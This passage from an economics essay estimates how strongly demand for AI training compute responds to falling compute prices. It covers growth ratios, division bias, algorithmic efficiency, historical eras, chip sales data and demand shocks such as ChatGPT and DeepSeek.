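$$R = \varepsilon + \frac{g_D}{g_A}$$

The growth ratio equals the true elasticity plus an error, which is larger when demand shifts faster or price falls more slowly. With price-performance growing 1.49x a year, the ratio is 0.24 too high if demand at a fixed price grows 10% a year, and 1.7 too high if it doubles every year.

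Turning the formula round gives the demand shift that each possible elasticity would require. The annual shift is 5 divided by 1.49<sup>ε</sup>:

| True elasticity | Annual growth in compute from lower prices alone | Annual demand shift needed | Share of log growth due to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2x | 4.1x | 12% |
| 1 | 1.5x | 3.4x | 25% |
| 1.5 | 1.8x | 2.7x | 37% |
| 2 | 2.2x | 2.3x | 50% |
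| 3 | 3.3x | 1.5x | 74% |
| 4 | 4.9x | 1.0x | 99% |

Every row reproduces growth of 5x a year, so the growth figures are as consistent with an elasticity of 0.5 as with an elasticity of 4. Choosing between the rows requires outside evidence about how fast demand was shifting.

The table also shows that the share of growth caused by cheaper compute depends on the elasticity. Price-performance makes up a quarter of the sum in the identity, but cheaper compute caused a quarter of the growth only if the elasticity is 1. At an elasticity of 2, it caused half of the growth, because the lower price also drew in some of the extra spending. At 0.5, it caused only an eighth, because spending would have fallen by 18% a year if demand had not shifted.

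The ratio gives an upper bound of 4.0 on the elasticity if demand at a fixed price never shrank, meaning g<sub>D</sub> is at least zero. The bound also assumes that labs could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price. Even if both assumptions hold, the bound is too high to settle whether demand is elastic.

### Why a time trend cannot separate the two

A standard way to allow for steadily rising demand is to add a time trend to the regression:

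$$\ln C_t = a + \varepsilon \ln A_t + \gamma t + u_t$$

The coefficient γ should pick up the demand shift and leave ε to measure the response to price. But if price-performance also grows at a steady rate, so that ln A<sub>t</sub> = b + g<sub>A</sub>t, the equation becomes

$$\ln C_t = (a + \varepsilon b) + (\varepsilon g_A + \gamma)\,t + u_t$$

The data identify only the sum εg<sub>A</sub> + γ, which is 1.61 for frontier training. An elasticity of 1 with γ at 1.21 and an elasticity of 2 with γ at 0.81 imply the same compute in every year. More years of smooth growth would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't help separate its two terms. Omitting the trend doesn't solve the problem, because it sets γ to zero and attributes all the growth to price.

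Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and about 100% a year afterwards, so the price of compute began to fall much faster. If demand had been shifting at a constant rate, this change could identify the elasticity. The annual growth factor of compute should then have become about 3.6 times as large if the elasticity is 2, but only 1.4 times as large if it is 0.5. However, public estimates for frontier training runs become scarce in early 2025, when the effect should appear.

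Chip sales data do cover the whole period, but they show growth slowing when prices fell, the opposite of what a fixed demand curve would predict. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, performance per dollar barely changed, but the computing power sold per quarter rose 7.6-fold, or about 5x a year. Over the next six quarters, performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold, while growth in the computing power sold slowed to about 3x a year. A regression with a linear time trend would imply that cheaper chips reduce purchases. A better explanation is that demand did not shift at a constant rate. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came before the large fall in price.

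### Division bias

A regression across individual training runs is also prone to division bias. Researchers rarely know what a lab paid per FLOP, so they may calculate the price by dividing estimated spending by estimated compute. If the compute estimate is 50% too high, the quantity is 50% too high and the price is a third too low. On a logarithmic chart, this error moves the observation along a line with a slope of −1, the slope of a demand curve with an elasticity of 1. Enough of these errors will make any demand curve appear to have an elasticity near 1.

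Its size depends on how much prices really vary compared with the errors. Let V<sub>P</sub> be the variance of the logarithm of the true price and V<sub>u</sub> the variance of the error in the logarithm of compute. If the errors are independent of the price, and spending and everything else are measured perfectly, the regression tends towards

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon V_P + V_u}{V_P + V_u}$$

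The regression estimate is a weighted average of the true elasticity and 1. Epoch AI's standard for a "confident" entry in its database is that the compute estimate falls within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time. If compute estimates meet that standard, and true prices fall within a factor of 1.5 of their average 90% of the time, the true elasticity gets a weight of only 12%. The estimate would then be 1.1 if the true elasticity were 2, and 0.9 if it were 0.5.

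The bias depends on how researchers filled in the missing figures. If they know the chip-hours and infer compute from an assumed utilisation, assuming too high a utilisation inflates compute and lowers the calculated price, so the bias appears. Cottier and colleagues sometimes work in the opposite direction, dividing estimated training compute by the speed achieved to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a cost per hour. An overestimate of compute then raises spending in the same proportion and cancels out of the price. This removes the division bias, but the calculated price is then just the chip's hourly cost divided by its assumed speed, with no separate evidence about what the lab spent.

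Errors in spending alone, by contrast, add noise to the price without changing the quantity, which pulls the estimated elasticity towards zero. This noise is considerable. Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range for an individual cost estimate at 0.3 to 4 times the central value for models trained on GPUs, and at 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on Google's chips.

The growth ratio of 2.6 from the older series could have a similar problem, because its price is calculated by dividing compute by spending. If compute had grown 5x a year instead of 4.17x, with spending unchanged, the ratio would fall to 2.2. With the separately measured chip price, the same correction would raise the ratio from 3.6 to 4.0.

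### Counting better algorithms

These figures all treat a FLOP in 2020 and a FLOP in 2026 as the same product, although better algorithms and data have made the later one more useful. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the efficiency gain as the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by this gain.

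If efficiency grows by a factor h each year, effective compute grows h times as fast as raw compute, and its price falls h times as fast. With h at 3, effective compute grows 15x a year and each dollar buys 4.5 times as much of it. The growth ratio drops to

$$R_E = \frac{\ln(5 \times 3)}{\ln(1.49 \times 3)} = \frac{2.71}{1.50} \approx 1.8$$

Labs' behaviour and spending haven't changed. The ratio fell towards 1 because a higher h raises the quantity and lowers the price in the same proportion. Any overestimate of h has the same effect as division bias.

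The value of 3 has some support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year. It looks only at open models, to remove the effects of competition on price, and divides out the falling cost of hardware, which leaves an efficiency gain of about 3x a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed about 4x, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. But other estimates vary enormously.

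At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6x a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9x a year.

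Higher estimates come from comparing released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, and its main estimate is 6x a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Each estimate implies a different growth ratio:

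| Source of the estimate | Annual efficiency gain | Growth ratio for effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6x | 2.4 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9x | 2.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3x | 1.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 1.4 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60x | 1.3 |

The highest figure is a poor guide to the price a frontier lab faces. A developer that is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to create the stronger model. A frontier lab has no stronger model to learn from, so its own efficiency probably improves more slowly.

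Some efficiency gains also result from buying more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. At that rate, a lab that enlarges its run fivefold gets about 20% more efficiency without developing a new algorithm. Counting this gain as a price fall that caused the larger purchase would reverse cause and effect. Experiments described in Epoch AI's essay found such an effect at small scales. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, had a 6.3x advantage over an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and a 26x advantage at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

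Patel and Han suggest that the main value of better model designs may have been to make very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and working within memory limits. A lab that can suddenly use ten times as many chips will want more compute at the same price, which is a shift in D in the demand equation.

### Has efficiency growth sped up?

New data from OpenAI suggest that an annual gain of 3x may be out of date. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, before reinforcement learning, on OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the models' log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times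 as fast.

Perplexity falls when a lab uses more raw compute as well as when it uses better methods, and OpenAI's curve combines the two, so it does not show that algorithmic efficiency is growing seven times as fast. The earlier period is also an odd baseline. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. It adds that a change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison and that the test set is small.

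*gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and more compute within a few months. If more compute explains much of the improvement, OpenAI's raw compute has recently grown faster than its earlier trend, which would raise the growth ratio. If better methods explain most of it, the ratio for effective compute has moved closer to 1. The published curve does not show which explanation is right, so it supports a wider range for h but not a new central value.

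### Which unit labs demand

Switching to effective compute changes the growth ratio, but it need not change the elasticity. Let H be the level of algorithmic efficiency, which grows by the factor h each year. Effective compute is then H × C, and its price is P/H. If labs' demand for effective compute has elasticity ε,

$$H C = D\left(\frac{P}{H}\right)^{-\varepsilon} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C = D\,H^{\varepsilon-1}P^{-\varepsilon}$$

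The exponent on the price of raw compute is still ε. Better algorithms shift demand for raw compute by a factor of h<sup>ε−1</sup> a year. They raise purchases of raw compute when demand is elastic and reduce them when it is inelastic, as in Jevons's argument about coal.

With efficiency growing 3x a year, the demand shift needed at each elasticity divides as follows:

| True elasticity | Total annual demand shift | Part due to better algorithms | Part left to explain |
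|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1x | 0.58x | 7.1x |
| 1 | 3.4x | 1.0x | 3.4x |
| 1.5 | 2.7x | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| 2 | 2.3x | 3.0x | 0.75x |

If the elasticity were 2, all other causes combined would have had to shrink demand by a quarter every year, which is hard to believe when AI companies were gaining customers and raising money. These assumptions lower the ceiling on the elasticity from 4.0 to 1.8. An elasticity of 0.5 would require other causes to multiply demand sevenfold every year. Both conclusions depend heavily on h. The ceiling would be 2.4 if efficiency grew 1.6x a year and 1.4 if it grew 10x.

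They also depend on whether effective compute is what labs want. It is closer to that than raw FLOP is, since customers pay for what a model can do. But the usual estimates mostly reflect pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki regards this stage as the main source of a model's intelligence, which other methods mostly harness. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn skills such as writing code. If a lab is putting most of its additional compute into reinforcement learning, the efficiency of that stage matters more to its decision. According to Epoch AI's essay, there is too little public data to establish a trend in that efficiency.

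Labs also pay for algorithmic progress, through researchers' salaries and experiments that use a large part of their compute. The full price of effective compute therefore falls more slowly than the price of running a finished training method, so a ceiling that ignores research costs is too low.

Raw FLOP is a more practical unit than effective compute for questions about chip sales, electricity use or a tax on compute, because hardware and power needs depend on how many operations a lab performs, regardless of how much the model learns from each one. The elasticity of demand for raw FLOP can be the same as for effective compute if the analyst treats better algorithms as one of the factors that shift demand.

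## Whether the figure is stable across eras

The growth ratio of about 4 comes from the years since 2020. If it mostly reflected how buyers respond to price, it should be similar in other periods, because compute was getting cheaper then too. If it mostly reflected shifts in demand, it should change whenever those shifts speed up or slow down. Data on training compute go back to 1952:

| Period and sample | Doubling time of compute | Doubling time of price-performance | Growth ratio |
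|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, milestone models | 21.3 months | 1.6–2.3 years | 0.9–1.3 |
| 2010–2022, milestone models | 5.6 months | 2.5 years | 5.3 |
| 2015–2022, large-scale models only | 9.9 months | 2.5 years | 3.0 |
| Since 2020, frontier language models | 5.2 months | 1.7 years | 4.0 |

When both series grow exponentially, the ratio is simply the second doubling time divided by the first.

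### Before 2010

The early compute figures come from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which collects estimates for 123 milestone systems. Among the 19 systems from before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. Nineteen systems is a small sample for 58 years, but the estimates range from about 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, so the slope is reasonably clear.

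The price of computing in those decades is less certain. Epoch AI's review of older studies lists doubling times for price-performance of 1.6 years, from William Nordhaus, and 2.3 years, from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Nordhaus counted computer instructions, while the 2.3-year figure is based on floating-point operations. Nordhaus's figure implies that spending per training run shrank by about 4% a year, and the other implies that it grew by about 9%. Spending is close to flat in any one year in both cases, but over 58 years the first rate would cut it to a twelfth of its starting level and the second would multiply it by 175.

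A ratio near 1 does not necessarily imply an elasticity of 1, because researchers could have produced it without thinking about the price of a FLOP. If a university replaces its computers every few years at the same cost, and its researchers run each experiment for about a week, their training compute will grow as fast as performance per dollar. But a 10% discount on the same computers would not lead them to train anything larger. In this case, the ratio measures the response to faster machines rather than cheaper ones.

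The amounts of money were also tiny. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates the cost of the hardware time in each final training run, assuming that a chip lasts two years. Its fitted trend for notable systems starts at $0.02 in 2009. Halving the price of compute would have saved a researcher one cent, so price could hardly have limited the model's size.

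### The deep-learning era

After 2010, compute growth rose from about 1.5x to 4.4x a year. Price-performance didn't improve faster to match. Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.46 years across 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021, slightly slower than older estimates for computers in general. If the demand curve were fixed and its elasticity constant, purchases would grow no faster than before unless the price fell faster. So demand must have shifted outward, or buyers must have become much more responsive to price.

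Researchers' switch from ordinary processors to GPUs may explain part of the change, because it made each operation cheaper and neither price series records that saving. If the switch had cut the price tenfold over the 12 years, the ratio for 2010–2022 would fall from 5.3 to 3.1. That is a large correction, but the ratio would still be clearly different from that of the earlier period. The switch was also well under way before 2010, since Sevilla and colleagues cite neural networks trained on GPUs as early as 2006.

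The small budgets help explain the size of the jump. On the fitted cost trend, the typical notable system still used only about $20 of hardware time in 2015, so researchers could scale up a thousandfold from two cents without asking anyone for money. Epoch AI tentatively describes the years from 2010 to 2018 as a "compute overhang", in which experiments were small relative to the hardware available. Developers then discovered that larger models worked better and caught up quickly. Beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed.

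The slowdown appears in frontier models. Compute for the ten largest models of their time grew 6.9x a year from 2010 to June 2020, but 4.2x a year after 2018. Combined with the GPU price trend, these rates give growth ratios of 6.9 and 5.1. Epoch AI is confident that growth slowed, but much less confident about when. Its 90% interval for the break runs from October 2016 to August 2019, and its estimate of the recent growth rate ranges from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, depending on the form of the break and the treatment of two AlphaGo models. The same tests show no reliable break after 2010 for notable models as a whole.

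Other choices matter less. The frontier trend barely changes when the sample grows to the top 20 models, and in a separate analysis, Epoch AI found similar results whether the data started in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

Over a short period, a single compute estimate can greatly change the growth ratio. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, released two and a half years earlier. That implies a growth ratio of about 0.6. But Epoch AI's more recent list of notable models puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's total, which raises the growth ratio between the two models to about 8.4.

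Model selection has a similar effect on estimates of spending growth. In the 2023 cost study, spending on large-scale models grew about 1.6x a year from 2015 to 2022, which gives a ratio of 2.6. Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.4x a year for the ten largest models over nearly the same period, which gives a ratio of 4.1 with the same GPU price trend. The 2023 study includes the caveat that very high estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero make later models look less exceptional.

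In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) also found that growth in the largest models had slowed. He attributed this to diminishing returns, which he expected were already weakening the drive for larger models. Since then, the training compute record has risen tenfold in 19 months, from Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025. That is 4.3x a year, about the same pace as after the 2018 slowdown, so there is no sign that returns diminished enough to slow growth further.

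The apparent fall from 5.3 in 2010–2022 to 4.0 since 2020 is not strong evidence of a change. Compute growth was slightly faster in the later period, so the lower ratio comes entirely from the price data, and the two periods use price series that measure different things. The older series counts 32-bit operations and gives every GPU model equal weight, while the newer one, which begins only in 2023, adjusts for number precision and weights chips by sales. Applying the older GPU trend to compute growth since 2020 would give a ratio of 5.7, slightly higher than the 5.3 for the earlier period.

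Large computing clusters provide a cross-check within a single dataset. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year. The implied growth ratio is 3.3, with a range of 2.8 to 5.3 across the 90% interval for cost growth. If training runs also lengthen by 1.4x a year, the ratio would be 4.6, because labs get more compute from each cluster by using it for longer.

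### Year by year since 2023

Epoch AI's quarterly chip data make it possible to calculate the ratio for individual years. They cover all AI chips and not just those used for frontier training. In 2025 dollars, spending was about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Performance per dollar rose 23% in the first step and 91% in the second. The growth ratios are

$$R_{2023\to24} = \frac{\ln(3.10 \times 1.23)}{\ln 1.23} \approx 6.5 \qquad R_{2024\to25} = \frac{\ln(1.63 \times 1.91)}{\ln 1.91} \approx 1.8$$

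The ratio is 2.9 over the two years combined. Demand would look extremely elastic from the first step alone but only moderately elastic from the second.

The first figure is fragile. Here is what happens when the calculation uses other periods or chips from the same table:

| Comparison | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full years, all chips | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Full years, without the H20 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
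| Full years, only the A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 | 12 | 1.6 |
| First quarter to first quarter | about 60 | 2.2 |
| Second quarter to second quarter | 12 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter to third quarter | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Fourth quarter to fourth quarter | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The estimate for the first step ranges from 3.5 to about 60 because the calculation divides by a price change close to zero. In the year to the first quarter of 2024, performance per dollar rose just 3% while the computing power sold rose sixfold. The 3% improvement could not plausibly have caused the sixfold increase. The estimate for the second step is steadier, between 1.6 and 2.2, because prices fell a lot whichever months are compared.

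The H20 shows how a change in the mix of buyers can look like a change in price. Nvidia designed this weaker chip for China to comply with US export rules, and it accounted for about 10% of spending in 2024. It lowered the average performance per dollar, although American labs were not paying more for their own chips. Excluding it raises the first year's improvement in performance per dollar from 23% to 33%.

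Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and other designers from 2024, so some of the growth in spending from 2023 to 2024 could come from wider coverage. The effect seems small, because spending on the Nvidia chips that the table lists by name rose 3.2x, about the same as the total. Epoch AI's summary of Nvidia's accounts suggests somewhat slower growth, with revenue from computing products rising 2.6x between the fiscal years that roughly match 2023 and 2024. Using that figure for spending would lower the first ratio to about 5.7.

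### Did the elasticity change, or did demand?

Both steps, and both earlier eras, are compatible with an unchanged elasticity if demand shifted at different speeds. The table shows how much demand at a fixed price would have had to change each year:

| Constant elasticity | 1952–2010 | 2010–2022 | 2023 to 2024, all chips | 2024 to 2025, all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2–1.3x | 3.8x | 3.4x | 2.3x |
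| 1 | 0.96–1.1x | 3.3x | 3.1x | 1.6x |
| 1.5 | 0.77–0.94x | 2.9x | 2.8x | 1.2x |
| 2 | 0.62–0.81x | 2.5x | 2.5x | 0.85x |

If the elasticity is 1, demand barely shifted before 2010, more than tripled each year after that, and then grew by 63% in 2025. This is plausible, because the surge in 2023 and 2024 followed the release of ChatGPT, and some slowing was likely once buyers were spending over $100 billion a year. An elasticity of 0.5 fits about as well. If the elasticity is 2, demand would have had to shrink by at least a fifth every year for almost six decades before 2010, and by 15% in 2025, even though AI companies were expanding quickly that year.

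A change in elasticity could also explain the data, but it takes more contrived assumptions. If demand for chips had doubled each year at a fixed price, the elasticity would have had to fall from 3.1 in the first step to 0.7 in the second. Many of the same companies were buying chips for the same purposes in both years, and it's hard to see why they would have become so much less responsive to price.

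The elasticity may well have changed over several decades. The price of compute has little influence on a project's size when compute is a negligible part of its cost, and more influence as compute's share of the budget grows. This would make frontier developers more responsive to price today than in 2009. But the growth ratio has moved in the opposite direction since the 2010s, which suggests that slower shifts in demand more than offset any rise in the elasticity.

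A single demand curve could also have different elasticities at different prices. Perhaps compute had to become cheap enough for deep learning to work at all, and the curve was much flatter below that price. Some of the boom after 2010 would then be a response to price, which would look like a demand shift in a model with a constant elasticity. This explanation is plausible for 2010, but it doesn't account for the drop from 6.5 to 1.8 within two years unless the curve also suddenly became steep again.

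### Chip generations and the timing of purchases

New chips arrive in generations, so prices fall in steps. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's H100 and H200 accounted for 71% of spending and its Blackwell chips for none. By the end of 2025, Blackwell had 79% and the H100 and H200 had 1%. A buyer who could get a GB200 in late 2024 paid about half as much per unit of computing power as one who bought an H100, but the industry average price did not fall to that level until the second quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the same rapid replacement. This timing explains much of the difference between the two yearly ratios, because most of the price drop came in the second yearly interval.

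Buyers can also move purchases from one year to another. Early buying fits the observed ratios better than delayed buying, since companies that rushed to secure H100s in 2024 would have needed fewer chips in 2025. If buyers had instead waited for Blackwell, sales would have been unusually low in 2024 and unusually high in 2025. That would make the first ratio lower and the second higher, the opposite of the observed pattern.

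A rush is especially visible in sales because chips last for years. A company that owns 100 chips and normally adds 10 a year might decide that it needs 200. It would then buy 100 in one year and perhaps 20 the next. Its purchases would rise tenfold and then fall by 80%, even though its stock of chips never shrank and the price never changed. The jump in sales after ChatGPT may partly reflect this kind of adjustment. If buyers could not get all the chips they wanted, the growth in sales would also reflect how fast Nvidia could expand production.

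The 2025 step suggests that the elasticity for all chip buyers is at most about 1.8, if demand at a fixed price did not shrink. But this is a short-run figure. Epoch AI argues that labs avoid very large expansions because the returns are uncertain and mistakes are expensive. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster alone cost nearly $10 billion. If labs respond to cheap Blackwell chips partly by planning larger data centres for 2027, sales in 2025 do not include that part of the response.

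Frontier labs may also have a higher ceiling than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is outside the leading labs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world total. If their compute spending grew 3x and 4x respectively in 2025, in line with Epoch AI's estimates of recent trends, and they got the average 91% improvement in performance per dollar, their ratios were about 2.7 and 3.1.

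### What a structural-break test could show

A structural-break test asks whether a relationship changed at some date. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after the date, and checks whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters. Epoch AI's study of compute trends uses the Bayesian information criterion for this:

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A lower score is better. For frontier models without the two AlphaGo systems, allowing a change in slope lowers the score by 21 points, and the fit with that change scores lower in every resampled dataset. This is good evidence that compute growth slowed.

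The chip series is too short for a similar test, because Epoch AI requires at least ten observations on each side of a break and the series has only 12 quarters. Those quarters are also not fully independent, since Epoch AI spreads Nvidia's fiscal-quarter sales over calendar quarters. An analyst who chose mid-2024 as the break after looking at the chart would need a stricter test than one who chose it beforehand. Almost any short, noisy series has some date at which two lines seem to fit better than one.

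Yearly data leave nothing to test at all. Three annual totals give two growth rates, which are just enough to solve for one elasticity and one constant demand shift:

$$1.337 = 0.207\,\varepsilon + g_D \qquad 1.135 = 0.647\,\varepsilon + g_D$$

The solution is an elasticity of about −0.46, the same kind of implausible result that a time trend gives for the quarterly data. Without the assumption that the demand shift is constant, there are more unknowns than equations.

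A longer series would make a change in the growth ratio easier to detect, but it wouldn't show the cause. The ratio equals the elasticity plus g<sub>D</sub>/g<sub>A</sub>, so it can change when buyers respond differently to price, or when demand shifts or price-performance improves at a different rate. The break around 2010 is large enough to rule out a single constant-elasticity curve with steady demand growth, but it can't be used to estimate the elasticity before or after the break.

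More recent data do not yet include another large fall in price. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI finds that the signs of this are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by July 2026. Rubin sales should eventually provide another price change to compare with Blackwell, though demand will probably be shifting then too.

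## How capability breakthroughs bias the estimate

A capability breakthrough lets AI models do something new and valuable, or convinces labs that larger models soon will. It raises the revenue a lab expects from each extra FLOP, so the lab wants a bigger training run even if the price of compute hasn't changed. Because compute is usually getting cheaper at the same time, using the growth ratio means attributing the whole increase in compute to the fall in price.

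With price-performance improving by 49% a year, a breakthrough that doubles demand within a year makes a true elasticity of 1 look like 2.7. If the price is rising when the breakthrough arrives, the calculated elasticity is instead too low or even negative.

### Image recognition and scaling laws

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two consumer graphics cards, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin. The result turned much of the field towards deep learning, but training budgets were then too small for anyone to announce. On the fitted trend in Epoch AI's 2023 cost study, spending on a typical notable system grew about 3.2x a year from 2009 to 2015, while GPU price-performance improved by about a third a year. Spending clearly grew for reasons other than price, but a single growth rate fitted to the whole period can't show whether growth sped up after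 AlexNet.

The scaling-law papers of 2020 showed that language models improve smoothly and predictably as developers train them with more compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei gives a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A lab that trusts such a curve can justify a very large run before anyone has tried one. Hardware was still improving by about a third a year, and labs did not publish training budgets that would show how their plans changed. Epoch AI found only one clear break in frontier growth, a slowdown before 2020, so the papers may have kept growth going without speeding it up.

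### The 2023 surge as a measure of demand

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the price of compute barely moved for the next year and a half, so 2023 is the best year for measuring a demand shift. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x that year, while performance per dollar was rising only 6% a year. Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next.

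Dividing out the response to price leaves the growth in demand at a fixed price, 6/1.06<sup>ε</sup>. The last column of the table instead uses a 27% improvement, the gap in performance per dollar between the H100 and the older A100 in early 2023. That would be the right figure for a buyer who switched from the A100 to the H100 during the year.

| True elasticity | Demand shift if performance per dollar rose 6% | Demand shift if it rose 27% |
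|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8x | 5.3x |
| 1 | 5.7x | 4.7x |
| 2 | 5.3x | 3.7x |
| 4 | 4.8x | 2.3x |

The average price changed so little that the size of the shift in demand hardly depends on the elasticity. Even with the largest allowance for the effect of price, demand more than doubled in a year.

Not all of this shift came from ChatGPT. Epoch AI also credits GPT-4 and the H100, and part of the surge was probably a one-time build-up of stock. But a shortage of AI chips in 2023 and 2024 may have kept sales below what buyers wanted. The figure also covers all chip buyers. For frontier training alone, an elasticity of 1 requires demand to shift by 3.4x every year. The surge makes a shift of that size plausible for one year, but not necessarily for six in a row.

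### Reasoning models and agents

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Compute was getting cheaper too, with an index of H100 rental prices falling from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025 (Crosley, 2025, *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*). Nvidia's first Blackwell chips also went on sale in the last quarter of 2024.

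The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their capital spending by 63% in 2024 and planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025. Better models and cheaper chips both gave them reasons to buy, and the spending figures alone can't separate the two effects. But Amodei's description of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models suggests that better models caused a large shift in demand. In early 2025, labs were spending so little on this training that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and they were working to raise it to hundreds of millions or billions. They would have increased that spending many times over even if compute had never become cheaper.

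In early 2026, demand and prices rose together. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) finds that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It links the rise to AI agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, and to image and video generation. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion. Supply also contributed, because expensive memory led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters. For Nvidia's newer B200 chip, the investor Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 had preceded or coincided with a jump in the rental price. But there were so many releases that some would fall near a price jump by chance.

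Capital spending plans rose as well. In January 2026, analysts expected the same four companies to spend about $475 billion that year (Insurance Journal, 2026). The companies' own forecasts totaled about $630 billion by February (Angelo, 2026) and $720–740 billion by October (EconoTimes, 2026). Some of the extra money buys no extra compute. Meta mainly cited higher component prices when it raised its forecast from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion (Meta, 2026).

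Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the capabilities index in September with a score of 166. Yet late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. A breakthrough can raise demand for compute while rental rates fall, if supply grows faster than demand.

### DeepSeek as a reverse test

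In January 2025, investors treated an AI advance as bad news for chip demand. After DeepSeek said it had spent only $5.6 million developing its model (Fortune, 2025), Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, a fall of almost 17% (Semafor, *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China’s DeepSeek*, 2025). Those investors were in effect betting that demand for compute was inelastic, so labs would use better training methods to save money.

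Within two weeks, the four big technology companies had announced plans for a combined $325 billion of capital spending in 2025 instead of making the cuts, according to TechCentral's *DeepSeek fails to deter $325-billion gamble of the century* (2025). Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion of this, when analysts had expected roughly $60 billion. In its first-quarter results, Meta (2025) raised its forecast for the year from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion, partly because hardware had become more expensive.

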